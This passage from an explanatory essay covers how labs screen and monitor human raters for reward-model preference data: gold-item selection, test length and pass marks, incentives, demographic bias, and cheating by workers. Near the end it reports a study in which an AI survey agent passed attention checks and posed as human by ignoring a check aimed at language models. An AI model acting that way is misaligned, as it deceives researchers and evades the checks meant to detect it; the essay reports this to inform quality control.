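A lab can write more pairs like the one about the race by damaging a good response. The writer might change a number, drop a condition the user set, or answer a slightly different question. As long as the original was good, the writer knows which response is better. It is best to make only one change per pair, so that a wrong choice has few possible explanations, and to put the mistake in the more attractive response about half the time.

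### Pairs on which a reward model is certain

Writing pairs by hand takes time, and they may not resemble what users actually ask. Liu and colleagues propose searching the lab's own unlabelled pairs for ones with an obvious answer. A reward model's scores for each pair give p, the probability that a person would prefer the first response. The certainty of the pair is how far p lies from one half. Doubling that distance puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

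c = 2 · |1/2 − p|

If p is 0.55, c is 2 × 0.05, or 0.10. The model's scores for the two responses differ by only about 0.2, slightly in favour of the first. If p is 0.99, c is 2 × 0.49, or 0.98, and the scores differ by about 4.6. A p of 0.01 gives the same certainty as 0.99, but in favour of the second response. The lab ranks all its pairs by c and takes its gold items from the top.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the most certain pairs have clear answers by running the Skywork reward model on six public data sets. These covered summaries, helpfulness, safety and ordinary chatbot conversations, and included a benchmark with some reasoning problems. In most of the data sets, the model's choice matched the recorded preference on more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. Accuracy was lower on the less certain pairs, and two smaller reward models gave similar results.

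An accuracy of 90% is too low for an answer key. If each item had a 90% chance of matching the human label, all the answers in a ten-item test would match only about 35% of the time. Some of the mismatches are presumably mistakes by the human labellers, but a candidate shouldn't have to depend on that. Liu and colleagues suggest having human experts review the model's selection and remove bad items. In their Prolific experiment, they also used a far stricter standard than the top tenth, with both gold items above 0.9999.

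The six data sets are also weaker evidence about human preferences than they appear. In one, UltraFeedback, the labels came from GPT-4. In another, Liu and colleagues kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, and counted the safe one as preferred. A reward model's accuracy on these two data sets measures how often it matches GPT-4 in the first and how well it recognises unsafe responses in the second.

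A deeper problem is that the method is circular. The lab uses a reward model to choose the test items, uses the test to choose raters, and then trains the next reward model on those raters' labels. Suppose the old model has learned to overrate responses that sound confident. Many of the pairs it is most certain about will contain a correct, confident response and a wrong, hesitant one. If the lab takes ten of these pairs and the more confident response is correct in nine, a candidate who always chooses the more confident response will score nine out of ten without checking any facts. That person then labels the next round of training data, where the confident response is often wrong.

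In this example, every answer in the key is correct, so experts will miss the problem unless they also look at what the correct responses have in common. The Prolific experiment can't show how serious the problem is, because a reward model also helped select the ordinary pairs on which Liu and colleagues measured accuracy.

The method also tests raters on the pairs for which the lab least needs their help. A label for the expected response moves the gap between the scores in proportion to 1 − p, so it moves the gap 45 times as much when p is 0.55 as when p is 0.99. Labs pay people mainly to settle close cases, and a test made of pairs where p is near 1 doesn't measure how well they do that.

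The same arithmetic also supports the method. Labelling the wrong response as better on the 0.99 pair moves the gap by an amount proportional to 0.99, nearly the largest effect one label can have. Careless raters make this mistake about half the time, and careful raters almost never do. A test made of pairs with near-certain answers is therefore a sensible way to look for the most damaging carelessness, as long as the lab doesn't treat a high score as evidence of good judgement.

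Liu and colleagues want gold items to have certain answers and to come from the same distribution as the rest of the work. These aims conflict because the pairs with the most certain answers are by definition unusual. If most pairs in a job are hard to judge, one with an obviously dangerous response will stand out. This is mainly a problem when gold items are hidden in paid work.

A lab can reduce the circularity by using the reward model to find possible items and asking people to decide. It could use a reward model from another developer, trained on different data, so that the next model is less likely to inherit the same bias. It should also look for pairs where the reward model strongly favours one response and every expert chooses the other. The selection rule would give these pairs the wrong answer in the key, but with the experts' answers they make excellent items, because a candidate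 who shares the model's bias will get them wrong.

These precautions also apply to answer keys drafted by language models. GPT-4 closely matched the experts on Zhang and colleagues' summaries, and models have improved a lot since, so a lab could reasonably use a current model to draft a key. But if the lab rejects everyone who disagrees with the model, it is paying people for labels the model could have produced.

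### Showing examples before the test

Some candidates who fail a test would have passed with a better explanation of the job. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) measured how much explanation helps. They recruited about 100 crowdworkers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning to judge how well simulated robots, cars and game characters behaved.

For one of the driving tasks, a left turn across traffic, experts first labelled 300 clips. Five crowdworkers then labelled clips under three conditions. In the first, they saw only a description of the task. In the second, they also saw five examples that the experts had labelled, with a detailed analysis of each. In the third, the researchers also filtered the labels by mixing in a few items that experts had already labelled and discarding labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. They reviewed the work as it came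 in and rewrote the task description when they noticed common problems.

Accuracy improved at each step and reached 98% agreement with the experts at the third. The last improvement is partly automatic, because the filters removed labels based on disagreement with experts and the researchers then measured agreement with experts. The improvement from the examples is more interesting because it didn't require discarding anyone's work. With five workers and one driving task, the experiment is too small to show how much examples would help with preference labels for text. But five worked examples take little effort to provide, and they would be worth including even if the benefit were much smaller.

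A lab should show candidates its examples before the test. Otherwise it will reject people for failing to guess what it means by "helpful". Each example should give the reason for its answer, as those in *Uni-RLHF* did, because candidates may otherwise draw the wrong conclusion. If the longer response happens to be correct in every example, some candidates will learn to choose the longer one.

### A ten-item test

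The following test is for a job in which raters compare chatbot responses to everyday requests. Under the instructions, raters should choose the response that helps the user more in practice, put accuracy ahead of tone, and prefer a response that corrects a false premise to one that accepts it. If both responses contain mistakes, they should choose the one with fewer.

| Item | The user asks for | Correct choice | Wrong choice | Correct choice is |
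|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An email complaining about a late train, in under 50 words | A plain email of 45 words | A better-written email of 110 words | Shorter |
| 2 | A vegetarian soup recipe | A detailed recipe with vegetable stock | A brisk recipe that adds chicken stock in step four | Longer |
| 3 | The day of a meeting, from a pasted series of emails | Thursday, with a note that the last email moved it | Tuesday, as in the first email | Longer |
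| 4 | Help cancelling a gym membership | Brief steps for cancelling it | Friendly, thorough steps for pausing it | Shorter |
| 5 | The reason Japan built the Great Wall | A one-line correction that it was China | A polished account of Japan's reasons | Shorter |
| 6 | Feedback on a cover letter that names the wrong company | Several criticisms, including the wrong name | Warm praise | Longer |
| 7 | Five countries in Africa | Four African countries and Peru | Two African countries, Peru, Nepal and Norway, with a fact about each | Shorter |
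| 8 | The price of an $80 coat after 25% off and then a further 10% off | $54, without the working | $52, with neat working | Shorter |
| 9 | The notice period in a two-page lease | 60 days, quoting the clause | 30 days, which is the lease's deadline for repairs | Longer |
| 10 | Whether a survey proves that coffee makes people live longer | No, because coffee drinkers may differ in other ways | Yes, quoting the survey's main figure | Longer |

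The first four items are easy and test attention. Anyone who reads the request and both responses to the end should get them right. The mistake in the soup recipe comes late to catch people who read only the opening lines.

Items 5 to 7 test whether candidates have understood the instructions. A candidate who thinks kindness is the criterion will get item 6 wrong. One who expects the right answer to be perfect may be confused by item 7, where both lists are wrong. The real work will contain many pairs where both answers are wrong.

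The last three items test skill, and a lab should replace them to suit the job. Programmers could compare two functions, one of which fails on an empty list, and attorneys could compare two readings of a contract. The coat question is a fair item for general work because its wrong answer comes from a common mistake, adding the two discounts to get 35%.

The ten test items don't include judging which poem is more moving or which joke is funnier, even if the paid work does. Those comparisons are a good use of human raters, but they have no answer key. A lab that wants raters with good taste in jokes has to decide whose taste counts, and should admit that it is selecting for taste.

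The lengths are balanced, so a candidate who always chooses the longer response will get exactly five of the ten items right, which is the average score for random guessing. A candidate who chooses the more polished or friendlier response will do slightly worse, since the wrong response is the more appealing one in six of the items. The software should shuffle the order of the items and which response appears on the left, so that a candidate who has seen the test can't share the answers as a string of ten letters.

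Which items a candidate misses is useful to know, as well as how many. A candidate who misses two of the first four items is probably not reading. One who misses only items 5 and 6 has probably misunderstood the instructions, and the lab could explain them and offer a second test with new items. One who misses only the last three may be a good rater for simpler work. These are guesses from a handful of answers, and a candidate who clicks at random will occasionally produce any of these patterns.

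The lab should also use the candidates' answers to test the items. Once about 50 people have taken the test, it can check each item by comparing candidates who did well on the other nine with those who did badly. The stronger group should do better on the item being checked too. If people who get everything else right usually miss the cover letter item, the most likely explanation is a fault in the item. Perhaps the letter names a parent company, so the "wrong" name is defensible, and only careful readers noticed.

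## Setting the length of the test and the pass mark

A lab with good items still has to decide how many to use and how many a candidate must get right. Probability settles much of this. Suppose a rater attends to a share h of the items and guesses the rest. Suppose also that attention leads to the right answer 95% of the time, since careful people slip too. The chance of a correct answer on any one item is then

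P(correct) = 0.95h + 0.5(1 − h)

A candidate who attends to every item is right 95% of the time, and one who guesses on every item is right half the time. A candidate who attends to 60% of the items and guesses the rest is right 77% of the time.

On a ten-item test with a pass mark of eight, a guesser's answers can form 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong. Of these, 45 have exactly eight right answers, ten have nine and one has ten, so a guesser passes 56 times in 1,024, or 5.5% of the time. The same calculation, with a higher chance of getting each item right, gives a pass rate of 98.8% for the careful candidate and 59% for the half-careful one.

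If 30% of applicants guess and the rest are careful, only about 2% of the people admitted will be guessers. That is a good result for a test that takes a few minutes, but most pools also contain people who are half-careful. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 300 guess, 300 are half-careful and 400 are careful. The test admits about 16 guessers, 176 half-careful people and 395 careful ones. The half-careful make up 30% of the people admitted, the same share as among the applicants. On pairs with a clear answer, the share of wrong labels falls from 24% to 12%, and the half-careful give well over half of the wrong labels that remain.

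A short test therefore removes candidates who guess but passes many who are only half careful. These figures are optimistic, because they assume that candidates will be as careful on the job as they are in the test.

### Longer tests and stricter pass marks

The obvious remedy is a longer test, but length alone does surprisingly little:

| Items | Pass mark | Guesser passes | Half-careful candidate passes | Careful candidate passes |
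|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 18.8% | 67% | 97.7% |
| 10 | 8 | 5.5% | 59% | 98.8% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.6% | 50% | 99.7% |
| 40 | 32 | Under 0.01% | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.1% | 29% | 91.4% |
| 20 | 17 | 0.1% | 29% | 98.4% |
| 40 | 35 | Almost never | 8% | 98.6% |

In the first four rows, the pass mark stays at 80%. Half-careful candidates average 77%, which is so close to the mark that whether they pass depends largely on luck, even with 40 items. The last three rows have stricter marks. With ten items, raising the mark to nine halves the number of half-careful candidates who pass, but it also turns away about one careful candidate in 12. With 40 items, the lab can set a mark that turns away nearly all half-careful candidates and hardly any careful ones.

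Manufacturers use a method called acceptance sampling to find the shortest test that will do. It dates from the 1940s, when the US military used it to check equipment on delivery, and *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) applies it to batches of finished labels. The inspector first sets the acceptable risks of rejecting good work and of accepting bad work. Suppose a lab will tolerate failing 5% of careful candidates and passing 10% of half-careful ones. It starts with a test that allows no mistakes, then calculates the minimum length that screens out enough half-careful candidates and the maximum length that still passes enough careful ones. If no length meets both limits, the lab allows one more mistake and recalculates.

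The test has to allow at least three mistakes, because no length works with fewer. With three allowed, the only length that works is 28 items, which makes the pass mark 25. Careful candidates pass this test 95% of the time and half-careful ones 9% of the time. Of the 1,000 applicants in the example, about 380 careful people, 26 half-careful ones and no guessers pass, and the share of wrong labels on clear pairs falls to 6%.

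Lengthening the test from ten items to 28 adds 18,000 items across the 1,000 applicants and keeps out another 166 careless people, or about 108 extra items for each person kept out. The hourly wage doesn't affect the comparison if the lab pays the same rate for testing as for labelling. If a label takes about as long as a test item, the longer test is worthwhile when each rater will go on to label 1,000 pairs, but not when each will label only 50. The lab also has to write the extra items, and it ends up with 406 raters instead of 588, so it must test more people to fill the same number of places.

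A project with a higher pass mark may need fewer raters. *Cheaper and Better* (2015), a study of how to choose workers, simulated 31 workers of very mixed reliability who each answered ten control questions. A method that kept fewer than ten workers produced more accurate results than one that spent its whole budget on the top scorers. The simulation combined several workers' answers to each item, but a preference pair often gets a single label, so each rater's accuracy matters even more.

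A lab can save time by ending the test as soon as the result is certain. In the 28-item test, a fourth mistake means failure whatever comes next. A guesser makes a fourth mistake after about eight items on average, and a half-careful candidate after about 17. Klie and colleagues also studied plans that stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough in either direction. On a set of film reviews with about 2% wrong labels, a plan with a fixed sample required 305 inspections, while checking one label at a time took 155 on average. In a hiring test, however, candidates can infer from a sudden ending that their last answer was wrong, and those who share this information could work out the answer key. Letting the test end only after every seventh item would make that harder.

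All these figures assume that the answer key is correct. If the key is wrong for one item in the ten-item test, a careful candidate must get eight of the other nine right, and the chance of failing rises from 1.2% to about 7%. This happens in practice. *SemStyle* (2018), a project on writing image captions in different styles, used control questions that its researchers had picked as clear examples. Workers still got some of them consistently wrong, so the researchers had to revise or remove those questions.

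### How many labels it takes to judge a rater

A lab could skip gold items and have an expert inspect a sample of each rater's ordinary labels, but the sample would need to be much larger. Klie and colleagues calculated the margins of error for a batch of 1,000 labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the margin is plus or minus 5.5 percentage points when an expert inspects 100 labels and 3.75 points when they inspect 200. An expert who inspects 100 labels therefore can't reliably tell a rater who is wrong 5% of the time from one who is wrong 10% of the time.

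Those margins assume that the expert can tell whether a label is wrong. Preference labels often have no right answer, and an expert and a rater may disagree only because the pair is a close call, which makes inattentive raters harder to detect. *How Humans Help LLMs* estimates how people's choices would divide on each pair in four preference datasets, then calculates the smallest possible error in telling a fully attentive rater from one who falls short of some level, such as attending to 80% of items. On three of the datasets, an inspector needs between 100 and 500 labels to bring the error down to a reasonable level. The fourth needs far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner.

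Even those numbers are a best case, because the calculation assumes the inspector knows the true division of opinion on every pair. If a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, the expert would have to check a few hundred. The paper points out that a lab that could afford this could have the experts do the labelling instead, but would then need a way to check the experts.

The alternative it proposes is to show raters some pairs twice and count how often they give the same answer. The two methods have nearly identical formulas:

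P(rater agrees with expert) = (1 + c·h) / 2

P(rater agrees with own earlier answer) = (1 + (1 − d)·h) / 2

Here h is the share of items the rater attends to. In the first formula, c is the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p is the chance that an attentive rater prefers response A and q is the chance that the expert does. The value of c is close to 1 when both would almost certainly choose the same response, and close to 0 when the pairs are toss-ups. In the second formula, d/2 is the chance that an attentive rater gives a different answer the second time. Each item reveals more about attention under the method with the larger coefficient on h, so checking raters against themselves is better when 1 − d is greater than c.

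Suppose p and q are both 0.82 on every pair. Then c is about 0.41, so an attentive rater agrees with the expert 70% of the time and a rater who attends to 60% of items agrees 62% of the time. Telling them apart with the same error limits as in the hiring test takes about 280 inspected labels. Now suppose attentive raters give the same answer both times on 95% of repeated pairs. The less attentive rater then does so on 77%. These are the percentages from the hiring test, so 28 repeated pairs are enough.

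The comparison depends heavily on how consistent each person is. An 82–18 split could mean that 82% of people firmly prefer A and 18% firmly prefer B, so each person's repeated answers will match, or it could mean that each person chooses A 82% of the time and B 18% of the time. In the second case, two answers from the same attentive person match only 70% of the time, as often as the rater and the expert do, so self-consistency has no advantage. Some simulations in *How Humans Help LLMs* assume that attentive raters reverse themselves on 1% of pairs, which seems optimistic for close calls.

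The first formula also shows why a test can be much shorter than an inspection of ordinary work. On a good gold item, p and q are both near 1, so c is too, and few ordinary pairs are as informative.

An older rule of thumb gives a similar number of gold items for a long job. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, by Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, studied how many gold items to use when workers estimate quantities such as prices. According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), the number should be about the square root of the number of labels the worker will provide, when the gold items alone determine the worker's score. For 1,000 labels, that is 32. The rule comes from numerical estimates, not choices between two responses, so its closeness to 28 is partly luck. But it makes sense for the number of gold items to grow with the job, and more slowly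 than the job does.

### Raters who aim for the pass mark

So far, each rater has had a fixed level of care, but real raters may adjust theirs once they know the rules. Suppose a lab hides gold items in the paid work and gives a bonus to everyone who gets at least 80% of them right. Adding gold items should make the bonus a better reward for care, since luck matters less. But a careful rater then also has reason to put in less effort, because the accuracy needed to be confident of the bonus falls towards the pass mark. To be about 99% sure of the bonus, a rater has to be right 95% of the time with ten gold items, about 88% with 100, and about 83% with 1,000.

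Liu and colleagues worked out what this does to the value of gold items. In their model, the lab chooses a payment rule and the rater then chooses a level of effort, weighing the pay against the trouble. Each extra bit of effort is at least as tiresome as the last, and the rater dislikes uncertain pay. The standard of comparison is an ideal in which the lab can see effort directly and pay for it. With a pass-or-fail bonus, adding gold items brings the lab closer to the ideal, but slowly. With n gold items, the lab's loss compared with the ideal shrinks in proportion to

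1 / √(n log n)

Going from ten gold items to 100 therefore divides the loss by about 4.5. If raters did not adjust their effort, the chance of misjudging them would shrink exponentially, and 100 items would be almost as good as perfect knowledge. The formula describes large n, so it is a rough guide for ten items. It gives only the rate of improvement, not the size of the loss in dollars.

The rate is slow because raters aim close to the pass mark. Their safety margin shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log n / n), slightly more slowly than the random error in their scores. Some raters who put in the intended effort therefore still miss the bonus by bad luck, and because raters dislike that risk, the lab has to pay them extra to accept it.

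Paying for each correct gold item works better in this model. *How Humans Help LLMs* proves that the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so going from ten items to 100 divides it by ten, and that no other payment rule can improve on that rate. More items help here by making pay steadier, so one item would be enough if raters didn't mind risk. A careful rater who can earn up to $10 from a single gold item gets either $10 or nothing. With the same $10 spread over 20 items, the rater gets about $9.50, give or take 50 cents.

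Liu and colleagues say one advantage of the bonus is that the lab knows roughly how much effort raters will make. With pay per item, effort depends on how each person values money and time. A lab that uses a bonus should therefore set the mark only slightly below the level of care it wants. *SemStyle* required 70% accuracy on its control questions, the standard on the crowdsourcing site it used. Under the assumptions of the ten-item example, a rater who attends to just 44% of the items will average 70%.

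People may not tune their effort this finely. An earlier analysis by the economists Frick, Iijima and Ishii assumed that workers choose from a limited set of effort levels, and found that pass-or-fail bonuses approach the ideal exponentially fast. That analysis is the better guide if raters either read the responses or don't. The slow rate applies if they can also skim, or read one response in full and glance at the other, which seems more realistic for long responses. But raters rarely know how many gold items there are, and without that number they can't calculate a safe margin.

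Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred gold items, partly because workers who share information can learn to recognise a small set. Their theory assumes that raters take equal care over gold items and ordinary ones, which is unlikely when the gold items are part of a hiring test.

### Who fails attention checks

A stricter test turns away a larger number of careful people, and they may not be a random selection. The best figures for a general population come from Rettig and Blom (2024), in *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*. They showed 4,026 members of a panel recruited at random from the German public a question about a referendum on Germany leaving the European Union. The question contained a hidden instruction to click a logo in the corner of the page instead of answering. When the instruction stood alone in a 58-word text, 79% clicked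 the logo, compared with 41% when it came near the end of a 347-word text.

Overall, 61% passed. The published breakdown implies a pass rate of about 52% for people with the least education and 66% for those with the most. About 57% of men and 65% of women passed, and people under 29 did worse than those in their fifties. Longer texts lowered the pass rate in every group but didn't clearly widen the gaps between groups.

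Rettig and Blom also tried flagging anyone who spent less than 0.3 seconds per word on the page, which produced a different bias. The rule flagged 10% of the sample even though they had followed the instruction, and 44% of these fast readers were highly educated, compared with 33% of the whole sample. A lab that combines gold items with a strict minimum reading time could reject fast readers for their speed as well as slow readers for their answers.

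Other studies find weaker patterns or none. Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research*, gave three kinds of attention check to 564 Americans on MTurk. Of these, 22% failed at least one, but failure was unrelated to gender, age, education or income. A sample of that size could easily miss a modest difference. Both results may also be right, because MTurk workers are self-selected and have far more practice at reading instructions on a screen.

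The device a person uses can affect whether they pass. In a YouGov survey in which 61% of people answered on a mobile device, removing a line break from an attention check significantly raised the pass rate on small screens. Younger, poorer and less educated people were more likely to be using phones, so the line break could make these groups look less careful. In the German study, however, smartphone users were more likely to pass than people on computers or tablets. A lab can avoid the problem by testing candidates on the kind of screen they will use for the job.

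The differences by ethnicity are the hardest to interpret. Non-white Americans did worse on Kane and colleagues' mock vignettes, and Agley and colleagues' checks left fewer people who reported being Hispanic. But according to the Pew Research Center, people who fill in online surveys dishonestly for money disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers are keen to recruit them. In a 2023 comparison with reliable benchmarks, survey errors for these two groups were nearly twice as large as for the whole population. Gallup also flagged Hispanic respondents more often overall, but found that patterns by age and ethnicity were inconsistent when it considered several characteristics together.

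A raw difference in pass rates is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that a test is unfair. Labs are better placed to investigate than survey companies because they can verify who their applicants are. A lab could also admit a few randomly chosen applicants who scored just below the pass mark and compare their labels with those of people who just passed. If the labels are equally good, the pass mark is too high.

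Difficulty with the language of a test can be mistaken for carelessness. Suppose a careful candidate works in a second language, misses an occasional nuance, and gets 85% of the items right. This candidate has an 82% chance of passing the ten-item test, compared with 98.8% for a careful native speaker, but only a 38% chance of passing the 28-item test. The longer test measures accuracy more precisely, so candidates whose accuracy is lower for a reason other than carelessness are more likely to fail it. The lab may be right to reject this candidate if the job involves subtle English prose, but if the job involves checking arithmetic, it should rewrite the items in plainer English.

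### What a narrower pool does to the reward model

Rejecting some careful applicants does little harm if they have the same preferences as those who pass, but it can bias the reward model if they don't. Suppose half the careful applicants are native speakers, of whom 70% prefer blunt answers to gentle ones, and half are second-language speakers, of whom 30% do, so the pool as a whole is evenly divided. With the pass rates above, 52% of the raters' labels favour the blunt answer after the ten-item test, and 59% do after the 28-item test. A reward model that fits the labels collected after the longer test will score blunt answers about 0.35 higher, even though every rater was careful and every label was honest.

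A typical check would have a smaller effect than the one in this example. In the German panel, removing everyone who failed reduced the share of people with the least education from 15.5% to 13.2%. Even if their preferences differed from everyone else's by 40 percentage points, the average would move by less than one point. The risk is greater when the test is strict, the groups differ sharply in both pass rates and opinions, and the paid work includes many pairs on which they disagree. Consistency filters can have a similar effect. When Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the more consistent raters of harmful prompts, the majority verdict changed on about one prompt in nine.

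Gallup advises researchers to check a sample's demographics whenever they remove people, and to make sure they can replace those they lose. A lab can replace the raters it screens out by recruiting more applicants from groups that fail more often, while keeping one pass mark for everyone. It should verify the characteristics it recruits for, since extra demand for a group gives people a reason to falsely claim they belong to it. It could also give more weight to labels from raters in under-represented groups, but if only a few of these raters remain, each one's mistakes and quirks will count for more.

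### Pay and second chances

Agley and colleagues paid nothing to people who failed their checks. If a lab did the same in hiring, careful people who failed by bad luck would go unpaid because of the lab's measurement error, and people who can't afford unpaid work might not apply. The Prolific experiment by Liu and colleagues is a fairer model, because only the bonus depended on the gold items. At half a minute per item, the 28-item test takes 14 minutes, so paying each candidate $18 an hour costs $4.20. Paying everyone will attract a few people who want only the fee, but ending the test at the fourth mistake limits the time the lab pays them for.

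A second attempt, with new items, rescues many people who fail by chance. It also gives careless people another chance to be lucky:

| Candidate | Ten items, one attempt | Ten items, two attempts | 28 items, one attempt | 28 items, two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 5.5% | 11% | Almost never | Almost never |
| Half-careful | 59% | 83% | 9% | 17% |
| Careful, second language | 82% | 97% | 38% | 61% |
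| Careful | 98.8% | Over 99.9% | 95% | 99.8% |

Retakes suit longer tests better. With the ten-item test, a retake lets in most of the half-careful people whom the first attempt stopped. With the 28-item test, a retake nearly eliminates false rejections of fully careful candidates, with only a modest increase in the number of half-careful people admitted. These figures treat the two attempts as independent, but a candidate who misread the instructions will fail both times unless the lab explains them in between.

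Rettig and Blom cite research in which a small but noticeable share of people read the instructions in attention checks and deliberately ignored them, and in which more people complied after a better explanation of why the checks were there. A lab should therefore tell candidates that it is testing them, and why. It should also let them dispute a result, because some workers for *SemStyle* successfully challenged the answers to its control questions.

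## Keeping raters careful after they pass

Passing a test shows that a candidate can work carefully for 15 minutes while trying to get a job. After 100 hours of labelling at two minutes a pair, a rater has judged 3,000 pairs, already has the job and is probably tired of it. Paying per pair also gives raters a reason to hurry. At 60 cents a pair, a rater who spends two minutes on each earns $18 an hour, while one who spends 20 seconds earns $108. Hourly pay removes that incentive, but a rater can then earn just as much by leaving the screen open and doing something else.

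Suppose a rater gets a perfect score on the hiring test and then labels 1,000 pairs that each have a clear answer. The rater reads all of the first 200 carefully, but only 60% of the next 800, and guesses on the rest. If careful reading gives the right answer 95% of the time, as in the earlier examples, about 194 of the 1,000 labels will be wrong, compared with about 50 for a rater who stayed careful. Both could have had the same test score, so the lab can tell them apart only by checking their later work.

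### Testing once or throughout the job

*Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data* (Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert, 2015) tested screening, training and bonuses on MTurk. According to Adam's class summary, some workers took a reading comprehension test first, some studied worked examples and had to label a few themselves, and some could double their pay by matching the majority's answer. The tasks included counting the people in a picture and rating how positive a tweet was. Screening and training both improved the work, and the bonus helped least. Among workers with no screening or training, those who could earn the bonus did worse than those who couldn't on all three tasks in the first experiment.

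Adam concludes that a worker who has passed a screening test or been trained once will provide good data for as long as they do the task. The results don't establish that, because they compare groups of workers and don't follow anyone through weeks of work.

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* studied jobs such as finding the objects in a picture, where workers can easily stop after the obvious ones. It used "visible gold", which are test items that workers receive feedback on. Testing workers both at the start and regularly afterwards sustained quality significantly better than doing only one or the other, and warnings and bonuses based on the results improved it further. The benefit could be smaller for preference labels, because their right answers are less clear than those for objects in a picture, but a lab has little reason to expect that one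 early test would be enough.

### False claims and repeated attempts

Some people who take a qualification test aren't eligible for the job. *MTurk Character Misrepresentation* (Sharpe Wessling, Huber and Netzer, 2017) describes a study for people who had written more than ten Yelp reviews. Almost 900 MTurk workers began it, and all but 33 left when the researchers asked for a screenshot as proof. Some who left may have written the reviews but not wanted to take a screenshot or reveal their Yelp account, so the number who lied is unknown.

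To measure lying more directly, the researchers first surveyed a panel of 1,108 workers about themselves, when no answer brought any advantage. They later advertised studies that were open only to certain people and counted the participants who changed their answers to get in. A control group answered the same questions when nothing depended on the answers.

| Requirement | Panel members who met it | Participants who had changed their answer to get in | Control group members who had changed their answer |
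|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a kayak | 7% | 83% | 4% |
| Being 50 or older | 13% | 43% | 0% |
| Having been raised Catholic | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| Being female | 49% | 25% | 0% |

Of the roughly 930 people in the panel who had earlier said they had no kayak, only about 121, or one in eight, lied to get into the kayak study. They still made up 83% of its 146 participants, because real owners were so rare. A lab that offers attorneys $400 an hour has the same problem, with a much larger reward for lying.

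Sharpe Wessling and colleagues recommend screening in two steps. The lab first asks about many characteristics in a separate paid survey, so nobody can tell which answer leads to more work. It then shows the job only to people who qualify. For a licensed profession, the lab can also check the candidate's name against the public register. Legal test items also give some protection if candidates answer them without help.

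Other people keep retaking a screener to try to pass it. In a study of fast-food customers, 1,754 workers passed a three-question screener, 149 of them after several attempts, and another 100 tried repeatedly without passing. The researchers had switched on a setting that blocks second attempts, but workers could get round it by clearing cookies or changing browser. Unlimited attempts would let guessers pass a short test. A guesser has a 5.5% chance of passing the ten-item test on one attempt, but about a two in three chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. A lab should therefore tie attempts to a verified identity, limit their number, and use new items each time.

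The person who does the work may not be the person who passed the screening test. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman found Facebook posts in which people buy and sell MTurk worker identification numbers. Occasional identity checks would make a bought account less useful, as would gold items in the paid work, because the buyer has to answer those personally.

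### Workers who pool their answers

Gold items are vulnerable because many raters see the same ones. If 400 raters each answer 32 gold items from a stock of 100, each item appears 128 times on average, while an ordinary pair may appear only once. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters Is Gold*, showed that workers can find gold items by sharing information. Their browser plug-in connects workers to a shared server that estimates which parts of a job are likely to be gold. In tests on data from a popular crowdsourcing site, the method remained effective against various kinds of shuffling and automatic generation of gold items. Checco et al., in *Quality Control Attack Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, add that the most common countermeasures are ineffective in practice.

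In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, a longer account of the research, workers with the plug-in spent more time on the flagged items but didn't neglect the others, so the overall quality of their work rose. But people who install such a tool to cheat may be less conscientious than people who use it in an experiment.

If a lab also sends some ordinary pairs to many raters, gold items are harder to spot and the lab can measure agreement. It can retire each gold item after a limited number of uses. It can also show raters some of their own earlier pairs again, which is harder to exploit because each rater sees different repeats and there is no answer key to share.

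### Raters who let an AI answer

A rater may also hand the work to a chatbot. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of MTurk workers had used a language model to summarise research abstracts. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) repeated the task on Prolific in July 2023 and estimated that about a third had done so.

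Later that month, the researchers randomly assigned 720 more workers to different instructions and screens. With no restrictions, an estimated 28% used AI. Telling workers not to use it and disabling copying and pasting reduced that to 16%. Asking for a summary in the worker's own words, without mentioning AI, made little difference. Only 11 of the 31 workers whose speed or pasted text showed they had used AI admitted it.

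The AI-written summaries kept 40% of the essential keywords, compared with 31% for the human ones, and were more similar to one another. A buyer who judged workers on keywords alone would have favoured those who used AI.

These rates are more than three years old and come from a writing task. Choosing between two responses takes less effort than writing a summary, so fewer raters may ask a chatbot. But the ones who do are harder to catch, because they can click the chatbot's choice and leave no text to check.

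Survey researchers also worry about AI agents that complete whole surveys by themselves. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested such an agent on standard attention checks, and it passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials. When one question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the agent typed 17 every time.

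Passing the checks doesn't show that such agents are common. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that an agent would also have to maintain a believable account on a site that tracks each participant's devices and history. They distinguish such agents from people who use AI to help with their answers. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply, and two of the reply's five authors have worked for or advised Prolific.

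Prolific also funded a study of how common AI agents are in online surveys. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's own detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. The flagged responses were poor, whereas chatbots that took the same survey outperformed humans on nearly all measures. The researchers therefore suspect that old-fashioned scripts, not chatbots, produced the flagged responses. Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the detector.

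For a lab, the main risk is probably a real person who gets answers from a chatbot. Such a rater has a genuine identity and a normal account history, so the safeguards that Rothschild and colleagues describe would have little to detect.

### Why AI can pass a mirror-task test

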